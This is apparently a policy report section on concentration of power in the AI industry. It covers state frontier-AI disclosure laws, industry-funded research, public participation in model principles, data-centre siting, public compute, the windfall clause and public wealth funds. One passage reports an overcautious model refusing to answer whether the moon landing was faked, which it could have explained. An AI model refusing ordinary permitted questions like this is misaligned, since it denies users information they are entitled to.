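California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the Illinois law also requires independent audits.

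New York's law is the only one of these with an ownership rule. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), it adds a registration programme that California lacks. The bill text from the New York State Senate requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to list only owners of 50 percent or more.

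The second threshold makes the rule nearly useless for tracking common ownership and cross-holdings. While OpenAI is private, it would have to name Microsoft, but Anthropic is now listed, so it would not have to name Amazon or Google, which together own 28 percent of it. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about what Anthropic earned every six minutes in the first half of 2026. The state can also bar an unregistered developer from operating a frontier model in New York, which would be a much stronger threat.

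The rest of the act excludes concentration through its definition of "catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. An industry that gradually becomes concentrated in a few companies causes no such incident. The public will also see little of what developers report. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the responsible office will begin issuing annual summaries with anonymised figures in 2028.

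The office has some room to ask for more, because it decides what the registration form contains and can add reporting rules that serve safety and transparency. It could ask which cloud companies a developer depends on and for how long, arguing that a supplier's failure might be a safety problem. Developers would probably object that this goes beyond the purpose of the act.

### Who studies AI, and who pays

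Independent researchers could fill some of these gaps, but much AI research takes place inside the companies they would need to study. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Stanford's AI Index, which uses a broader category of "notable" models, attributed nearly 90 percent of those released in 2024 to industry.

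Companies can influence research without telling anyone what to conclude. A university group that gets free use of a company's model will study questions that need that model. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at a frontier developer has a reason to choose a topic that developers like. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found in 2020 that companies' AI research covered a narrower range of topics than universities' and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and compute. Abdalla and Abdalla reported in 2021 that, of the AI professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies.

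Neither study shows that the money changed anyone's findings. There is better evidence in medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device studies found that industry-sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach conclusions favourable to the sponsor. Medical researchers can compare many trials of the same drug, but nobody has a comparable set of studies on whether AI companies have too much power.

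Even careful projects have close ties to the industry. One of the leaders of the transparency index took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the index came out. Wan and colleagues disclosed this, said the scores were already final when he took the job, and had a colleague review his contributions. Industry research can also reveal things outsiders can't learn. Anthropic published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude, which made it one of the more open developers about how people use its models, but the company chose which questions the analysis would address.

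Epoch measures compute, Forethought and Formation Research study how AI could let a small group take control, and the AI Now Institute studies the industry's market and political power. Probably only a dozen or so people work full-time on extreme concentration of power caused by AI, and much of their work is about deliberate power grabs. Economists who study market power have better tools for studying concentration that nobody planned, but most of them work on industries with older data.

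Some of the open questions look answerable:

- How concentrated is the market for renting AI chips, as opposed to cloud services in general? A competition authority could settle this by requesting sales figures from about twenty companies.
- How costly is it to lose a supplier? OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic are natural experiments. Researchers could compare users, prices and delays before and after.
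- Does spending more on development win a disproportionate share of customers? The answer would show whether growth in the AI market makes room for more developers.
- Do legislators sponsor fewer AI bills after a super PAC attacks a colleague?

Research can't settle how much concentration is too much, because people who agree on every number above could still disagree about whether to accept higher prices or less competition in return for safer models.

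### When disclosure changes behaviour

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied disclosure rules in areas ranging from mortgages to toxic waste in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that publishing information achieves little by itself. People have to come across it when they are making a decision, understand it, and have another option. The organisation that disclosed it then has to notice the change in their choices and have a reason to respond. Rules fail if any of these steps is missing. For example, the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced in 2002 warned people that the threat was "elevated" but gave them nothing useful to do about it.

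Their favourite success was in Los Angeles County, which began making restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. A diner sees the grade at the door and can go elsewhere. Early research found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the data in 2019 and attributed the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak. So even a rule that fits the theory almost perfectly may have achieved less than people thought.

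Information about concentration is of little use to consumers. Someone who learns that a chatbot runs on Google's chips can switch to another chatbot, but that one probably depends on the same few suppliers. Procurement officers can do more with it. If a ministry's two AI suppliers rent from the same cloud company, the ministry's backup could fail along with its main system. An officer who knows this can require in the next contract that the two suppliers use different infrastructure.

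Mortgage lending shows what groups can do with data when they can take it to a regulator. Since 1975, American lenders have had to report where they make home loans. A 1977 law told regulators to consider how well a bank served poorer neighbourhoods before approving a merger or a new branch. Community groups used the loan data to object to mergers, and banks that wanted quick approval promised to lend more. In 1988, an Atlanta newspaper used loan data to show that banks lent much less in black neighbourhoods than in white ones with similar incomes. The next year, Congress made lenders report the race of applicants too.

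Publishing the wrong information can reduce competition in a concentrated market. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping that customers would bargain harder. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded that the suppliers could now see who was giving discounts, which made it easier to avoid undercutting one another. The same could happen with AI chips if a monitor published what each cloud company charged each developer. A monitor could more safely publish who owns what and how long contracts last, and give current prices only to regulators.

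### What the public knows and wants

The public's knowledge of AI is patchy. In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot, only 30 percent of American adults could identify all six of the everyday uses of AI they were asked about. Ownership and supply contracts are much more obscure than these uses.

In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 55 percent of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Fifty-eight percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried that it would go too far. But 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent wanted rules for safety and data security even if the rules slowed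 AI development.

These answers suggest support for outside scrutiny, but they are weak evidence of what people think about concentration. Someone who wants more control over AI may be thinking of a job application or a child's homework, not who owns the data centres. A better survey would include a trade-off, such as paying 10 percent more for AI services to have twice as many suppliers.

### Findings that led to action and findings that did not

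The main objection to monitoring is that information changes little without the authority to act on it. The history of Standard Oil supports this but also shows the value of information. In 1903 Congress created the Bureau of Corporations, which could compel companies to hand over documents. In May 1906 the bureau reported that Standard Oil was getting secret low rates from railroads, and the government sued the company that November. The law against monopolies had existed since 1890, so officials had the authority to act long before these findings.

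Public embarrassment has sometimes been enough to make companies fix a problem. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' face-analysis software in 2018 and found that it misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, but rarely made a mistake with lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, all three companies had greatly reduced the errors. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not included, misjudged about 31 and 23 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. That comparison is good evidence that naming the companies made a difference. But they could fix the problem by retraining a model, which also gave them a better product, whereas a company can't reduce its market share that way and wouldn't want to.

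The transparency index shows how pressure on AI developers to disclose information can fade. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) found that developers released new information on an average of about 16 indicators each after the team asked them for reports. A year later, half as many companies took part. Participation was voluntary, and no company had clearly lost customers because of a low score.

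Other findings reached people with authority but had little effect. In 2020, staff of a congressional committee published a report of about 450 pages on the market power of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. A Senate bill to stop such companies from favouring their own products won support from both parties in committee in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. The FTC's 2025 study of AI partnerships also ended without a case. More evidence would probably not have changed either outcome, because the report's supporters lacked votes and the FTC study came out days before a change of government.

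The timing of monitoring matters because collecting data takes years, while the political chance to use them may last only months. After the summer's AI hacking incidents and the 2026 elections, legislators had more reason to act on AI than before. A government that did not already have a reliable record of who owned compute over time would probably have missed that chance.

### Does reporting favour large companies?

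Like audits, reporting rules burden small companies more than large ones. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent just after the law took effect in 2018, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. Websites tended to drop small suppliers and keep Google. The GDPR's effects are probably larger than those of a reporting rule, though, because it restricts what companies may do with data.

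The frontier AI laws limit the problem by setting high thresholds. New York's law covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, that would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, so a company that can pay for the training can also afford to write a report. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't have to register or publish a safety framework, though they still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models.

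High thresholds work even better for monitoring concentration than for safety, because a small developer might release a dangerous model but can't own a large share of the world's compute. Governments could also get most of the data by having Nvidia and the few other companies that design AI chips report where their chips go, so that thousands of buyers wouldn't have to. The server assemblers that sell many of Nvidia's chips would also have to report, and some chips would still be lost to smuggling.

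The complaint that state laws differ is more reasonable, because a developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois will have to follow three sets of rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York has already removed some of the differences. A single national form would remove more and could include the questions about owners and suppliers that the state laws leave out.

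## Community involvement, public computing and wider ownership

Knowing who owns AI compute does not give anyone a say in how the owners use it. People who want more than information can ask to take part in decisions, to use publicly owned computers, or to own shares in the companies. These measures can give people a hearing, computing time or a yearly payment while the same few companies go on making the decisions, although supporters often describe all three as ways to spread power.

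### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of involvement by how much power they give people over the result. Arnstein had advised the US government on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had seen officials call almost anything participation. She wrote that participation without a transfer of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". The AI examples in the table are not hers.

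| Rung | What participants can do | What it might look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and therapy | Nothing, since the aim is to win their support or change their attitudes | A company sets up an advisory council for publicity |
| Informing | Learn what the organisers plan | A developer publishes the rules for its model |
| Consultation | Give opinions that the organisers may ignore | A developer surveys the public about those rules |
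| Placation | Advise from a few seats on a board that can outvote them | Residents get one seat on a data centre's advisory board |
| Partnership | Negotiate, under rules that neither side can change alone | Residents sign a contract with a data centre's developer |
| Delegated power | Decide, through a majority of seats or a veto | Residents hold a binding vote on a data centre |
| Citizen control | Run the programme | Residents run a data centre that the town owns |

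New Haven, Connecticut, went from near the bottom of this ladder to near the top. Officials told 300 residents that they were taking part in planning, then asked for a show of hands on whether anyone wanted a health clinic. Residents later demanded control, and their neighbourhood corporation got 11 of the 21 seats on the planning board and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, though the city council could still veto the plan. Arnstein counted about fifteen cities, out of the first 75 in the programme, that shared significant power with residents, and all but one did so only after angry demands from residents.

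She also noticed that the results of a consultation depend on which options people know about. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them didn't know that free health insurance was possible. So it helps to ask which decision any participation exercise could change and who drew up the list of choices.

### Public input into model behaviour

In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public write the principles for an AI model. Anthropic was already using Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing Anthropic's list with one from 1,002 American adults.

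A survey company chose participants who matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements about how an AI should behave before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

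Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so that a large group could not outvote a smaller one. If 95 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, below the cut-off of 0.723. If the first group was twice as large as the second, the statement would have missed the cut-off even though 80 percent of all participants agreed with it.

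*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection holds for minorities too small to form a group of their own. A statement that harmed 5 percent of people, spread evenly across both groups, would score about 0.9 and easily get in if everyone else supported it.

About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in which list they were trained on. The models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the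 other model refused to answer.

This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this.

The participants chose the principles for a research model, but Anthropic decided what went into its products. Anthropic said when it released Claude 3 in March 2024 that it had taken one new principle from the project, about respect for disability rights. The exercise was also limited to what a list of principles could change. The researchers left out a suggestion that an AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so. Participants did not vote on prices, suppliers or who should own the company.

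Developers have continued to ask the public for opinions while making the decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI also had one of its models rank the answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They didn't ask the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

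The company had a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they had little reason to consider whether a permissive rule would let someone run political manipulation on a huge scale. But the same argument would justify an internal veto over any public decision. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

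Anthropic published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers for their feedback. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the document ranks Anthropic's instructions first, then those of the businesses that use Claude, then those of individual users. Lawfare, a legal publication, says it is not yet known whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any authority to amend it. Until they have that authority, these exercises amount to informing and consultation, however well the companies run them.

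### Citizens' assemblies

Participants in these projects voted or ranked answers largely on their own. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting the selection to match the population. Members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the question over several days or months, and make recommendations.

The effect of a citizens' assembly depends on who has promised to act on its recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion. The government put the question to a referendum the next year, and two thirds of voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to send the proposals of a 150-member climate convention to parliament or a referendum "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. In March 2024, an assembly of about 450 people in Taiwan discussed fraudulent online advertisements,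 many of them made with AI. That summer, parliament passed a law making platforms responsible for checking who pays for advertisements. The Irish and Taiwanese assemblies were advisory, so even an assembly without formal power can lead to binding rules if politicians want to use its results.

Assemblies on AI itself have mostly been consultative. NICE, the body that advises the British health service on treatments, is planning a public dialogue on AI that could change how NICE assesses AI products for hospitals. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing proposals in 2026, wants to include community assemblies in international negotiations.

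Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a much more ambitious assembly that represents the world's population and is independent of AI developers and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone takes part, but any of them can catch a hare alone. All the hunters would prefer the stag, but they settle for a hare if they fear that someone else will leave.

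Suppose a developer values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. It should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. Better information could raise its confidence above that level, and it would then slow down without anyone forcing it to. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators hired by the companies cannot fully reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government.

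The argument for using an assembly to coordinate a shared slowdown depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If a developer could gain 5 by racing while its rival slowed down, it would race even if it were certain the rival would slow down. The assembly would then need governments willing to enforce its decision. A shared slowdown would also leave ownership unchanged.

An older objection to participation is that organised groups capture it. In 2018, Einstein, Palmer and Glick found that people who spoke at public meetings on housing in Massachusetts were older and more likely to own their homes than other voters, and that most of the speakers opposed new housing. In AI, the people with the most time to attend meetings may well be those a company or campaign pays to attend. Choosing participants by lottery largely prevents this, though people can refuse the invitation, and the organisers still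 choose the question and the experts.

Ibison's *AI and countervailing power in the UK* reports on a 2024 workshop of campaigners, academics, trade unionists and others who want a counterweight to large technology companies. Participants said they were short of money and information and had no simple shared demand. Some contrasted this with the campaign for Britain's Online Safety Act, in which children's charities, fraud victims and other groups united behind the idea that platforms owe their users a duty of care. A similarly simple idea is harder to find when concentration results from thousands of contracts and share purchases.

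### Local decisions on data centres

Residents have had more direct influence over data centres, because they need land, electricity and often water, and local governments usually control at least one of these. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Delays accounted for about three quarters of that total.

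In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. Google withdrew its plan for a data centre in Indianapolis in September, shortly before the city council was due to vote on it, and in December the council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected another company's proposal. Dozens more cities had voted for restrictions by the 2026 midterm elections. These votes were binding, so they rank well above a survey on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, although residents usually act through their elected councils.

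A city's refusal can move a project without stopping it. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously not to annex the site of a data centre called Project Blue, which had been counting on city water. The developer continued outside the city limits and switched to an air-cooled design, which saved a lot of water. State regulators approved the project's electricity contract that December.

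A town's bargaining power depends on how much more it would cost the company to build elsewhere. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion and the next-best site would add 2 percent. The company should then be willing to give the town up to $760 million in payments or design changes. If the town asks for more, the company moves and the town gets nothing. That limit is higher if the site already has a grid connection that would take years to get elsewhere. It also rises as other towns refuse, so opponents in different places help one another even without coordinating.

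Residents can put the concessions they win into a community benefit agreement, a contract in which a developer makes specific promises and community groups usually agree to support the project. In 2001, the developer of an entertainment district in Los Angeles promised local hiring, affordable housing and money for parks. In 2025, Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated such an agreement with the developers of two data centres. These agreements can be a partnership if residents have their own lawyers and the contract includes deadlines and penalties, but otherwise they may be closer to placation.

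Pressure in many places can also change a company's general policy. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of supplying its data centres, and to stop asking for local property tax reductions. Such promises protect households from some of the costs of AI, but they don't give residents a share in the computing power.

States can make it harder for companies to play one town off against another. Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, so the state's rules on electricity are particularly important there. Under a 2025 law, anyone who wants to connect a site that uses 75 megawatts or more must disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas and pay at least $100,000 for a study of the connection. The grid operator can also make new sites of this size reduce their electricity use in an emergency. A company can still go to another state,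 but that is a bigger move than going to another county.

Local opposition to data centres could increase concentration. A hyperscaler can pursue twenty sites at once and wait two years for one of them, while a new cloud company may have only one site and investors who won't wait. If permits become scarce, companies that already have data centres will have an advantage that newcomers can't easily match. A town may have good reasons to refuse a data centre, such as its noise or electricity use, but the refusal is unlikely to spread ownership.

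### Public computers

Governments can also give people access to computing power that the large companies do not control. In January 2024, the US government began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers computing time, data and models. A government task force had estimated that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about that much on capital equipment every 27 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The pilot relied on donations from some of the industry's largest companies, including $30 million in technology and support from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft.

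By October 2025 the European Union had selected 19 AI factories, which are public supercomputing centres that help researchers and small companies use their machines. The most powerful computer in the network, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In April 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, which public and private investors would finance together.

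India's government signs up private cloud companies and subsidises the price for start-ups and researchers, rather than building its own supercomputer, which would take longer. By late 2025, the programme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table compares these programmes with Google by counting each chip as one H100.

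| Programme | AI chips | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 0.5% |
| India's subsidised chips | About 38,000 | 0.8% |
| Five EU gigafactories (planned) | About 500,000 | 10% |

If the gigafactories used chips each rated at 2.5 H100s, they would reach a quarter of Google's 2025 total, but Google will have far more by the time they are finished. Most of the chips in these programmes come from Nvidia, though India's pool also includes some from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. Public computing can spread the use of computing power, but it also adds to demand for chips from the same few designers and from TSMC.

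Small public computers can still be useful. Training a model at the threshold of New York's frontier AI law takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, which JUPITER could supply in about four months if it did nothing else. Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, a language model they released in 2025 along with its training data and methods. Apertus was far from the best model available, but anyone can inspect how it works, and researchers can study it without having to stay on good terms with a company.

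Cost and slowness are serious objections to publicly owned computers. European officials signed the contract for the JUPITER supercomputer in October 2023 and opened the machine in September 2025, by which time Nvidia was selling a newer generation of chips. A public body also has to choose whose projects get time on the machine, and well-known universities are better at writing applications than small charities. Renting, as India does, is faster and lets the government change suppliers, but the rent goes to private owners and the public has no machine when the contract ends.

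A more radical idea is to use the data centres that companies already own. In Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), B Cavello of the Aspen Institute suggests reserving 20 percent of a data centre for publicly accessible uses. A fifth of the compute that the five largest owners held at the end of 2025 would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than a hundred times as much as JUPITER has. US cable television is a precedent. Since 1984, federal law has let local governments require cable companies to set aside channels for public, educational and government use.

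A town could demand something similar in return for a building permit, but the companies would probably fight any national rule in court. The owner would still run the building, choose the chips and know who was using them. Cavello wants to make sure that the big companies "aren't the only players in town", which requires both machines and people who can build models to run on them.

### The windfall clause

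Wider ownership would share the profits from AI rather than the machines. For example, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large. They would sign before anyone knew which company would earn that much, when the expected cost would be low because each company would have only a small chance of having to pay.

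*The Windfall Clause* defines large profits relative to world output. In its example, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a little below the actual figure, a company with profits of $200 billion would owe $1 billion, and one with profits of $5 trillion would owe $809 billion.

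This design works much better against a single winner than against emergent concentration. If five companies earned $1 trillion each, they would together earn the same $5 trillion but owe only $9 billion each, or $45 billion in total, even if largely the same people owned all five. Basing payments on the whole industry's combined profits would fix this, though a company might then have to pay because its competitors had done well.

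Early promises may also not last. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion, and the nonprofit received shares instead. A promise that depends on a company's continued consent is weakest once profits are large enough for the promise to matter. Other companies, if willing, could sign a clause that outsiders can enforce in court.

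### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund would own shares on behalf of citizens and could pay them a dividend. Norway and Alaska have funds built from oil money. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, Norway's is worth $2.3 trillion, and Alaska's pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 in a typical year.

A modest AI fund would pay much less than that. If the US government held 5 percent of companies worth $20 trillion, its shares would be worth $1 trillion. Paying out 4 percent a year would distribute $40 billion, or about $118 for each of 340 million people. If share prices halved, the payment would fall to about $59.

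The fund would also have to sell shares every year to raise the cash, because AI companies reinvest most of what they earn and pay dividends far below 4 percent. If it sold 4 percent of its holding each year, it would have about half of its original shares after 17 years. The fund could still be worth more in dollars if share prices rose quickly, but the public would own a shrinking part of the industry.

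Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger fund in June 2026. Companies would hand over half of their stock once they reached $200 million in annual AI sales, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Those figures are consistent, since a 5 percent annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 each. Sanders said the public would lose nothing if the AI bubble burst, because it would not have paid for the shares. But if the payments stopped, people who had come to rely on them would lose that income.

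TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* says the bill has virtually no chance of passing. The general idea of giving the public a stake in AI has much broader support. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and President Trump has talked about the government buying shares in AI companies. His advisers reportedly disagree about whether to put the shares in a national fund or in investment accounts for children.

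A tax on half of a company's stock could hurt newcomers more than it hurts established companies. A start-up worth $2 billion might normally sell 10 percent of its shares to raise $200 million. If investors expected the government to take half of their shares later, they would want about 20 percent for the same money. Google, by contrast, can pay for a new data centre from its advertising revenue without selling shares. A much higher sales threshold, or a tax that rose gradually with a company's size, would reduce this problem.

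### Income without control

A dividend spreads income, but the people who receive it have no say in the company unless the shares vote. Even then, they may not have enough votes to control it. A fund that owned 5 percent of Meta through ordinary shares would have about 2 percent of the votes, because Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes. If the Sanders plan applied to the whole of Meta and the fund received ordinary shares, it would own half of the company but have only about 31 percent of the votes, while Zuckerberg would still have about 42 percent. He would need some support from other shareholders, which he doesn't need today, but the public would still be well short of control.

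If the fund gets enough votes to decide what the companies do, the concern about common ownership applies to it too. In the earlier two-firm example of shared shareholders, suppose a public fund owns half of each firm, with one vote per share, and each firm has one other large shareholder with 10 percent and no stake in the rival. If managers served their shareholders in the way the theory assumes, the price would rise from 40 to about 54.6, close to the 55 a monopolist would charge. The fund's beneficiaries would then get larger dividends but pay more for AI.

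Giving a public fund votes in AI companies might weaken competition, but without votes the fund would not change who controls them. The law could reduce the risk to competition by restricting the fund's votes to certain matters, such as safety policies, mergers and political spending, and barring it from influencing prices or managers' pay. Because the public also buys AI services, the fund could be instructed to consider customers as well as profits, though the effect would depend on the people carrying out those instructions.

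Under the Sanders bill, those people would be a seven-member commission nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* describes the commission as independent and bipartisan. But a government that owned half of every large AI company, regulated all of them and bought their products would have enormous power over what AI is allowed to do. In another dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, a president might press the commission to have the company's limits removed from inside.

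Long, staggered terms would stop one president from choosing all seven members at once. A citizens' assembly could also set the fund's voting policy, giving ordinary people delegated power, the rung just below the top of Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein took the arguments against community control seriously, including that it can be costly and inefficient and that new leaders can be as opportunistic as the old ones. She replied that the people demanding control had seen every other approach fail. That reply is weaker for AI, because governments haven't yet tried many of the alternatives.

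A fund could also make the government less willing to regulate. The New Republic points out that taxpayers would depend on the success of companies whose data centres many of them oppose and whose products might take their jobs. A safety rule that cut AI share prices by 10 percent would take $700 billion off a $7 trillion fund and about $100 a year off every American's payment. Cavello worries that settling for part-ownership means accepting defeat on other kinds of regulation, which would leave the public as just "passengers on this ride".

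Norway avoids much of this conflict. Its fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government does not regulate most of the companies it invests in, and the fund caps its stake in any one company at 10 percent. A small country could copy this by buying small stakes in American AI companies, as Norway's fund already does with Nvidia and Microsoft. The United States can't, because it has to regulate most of the companies it would want to invest in.
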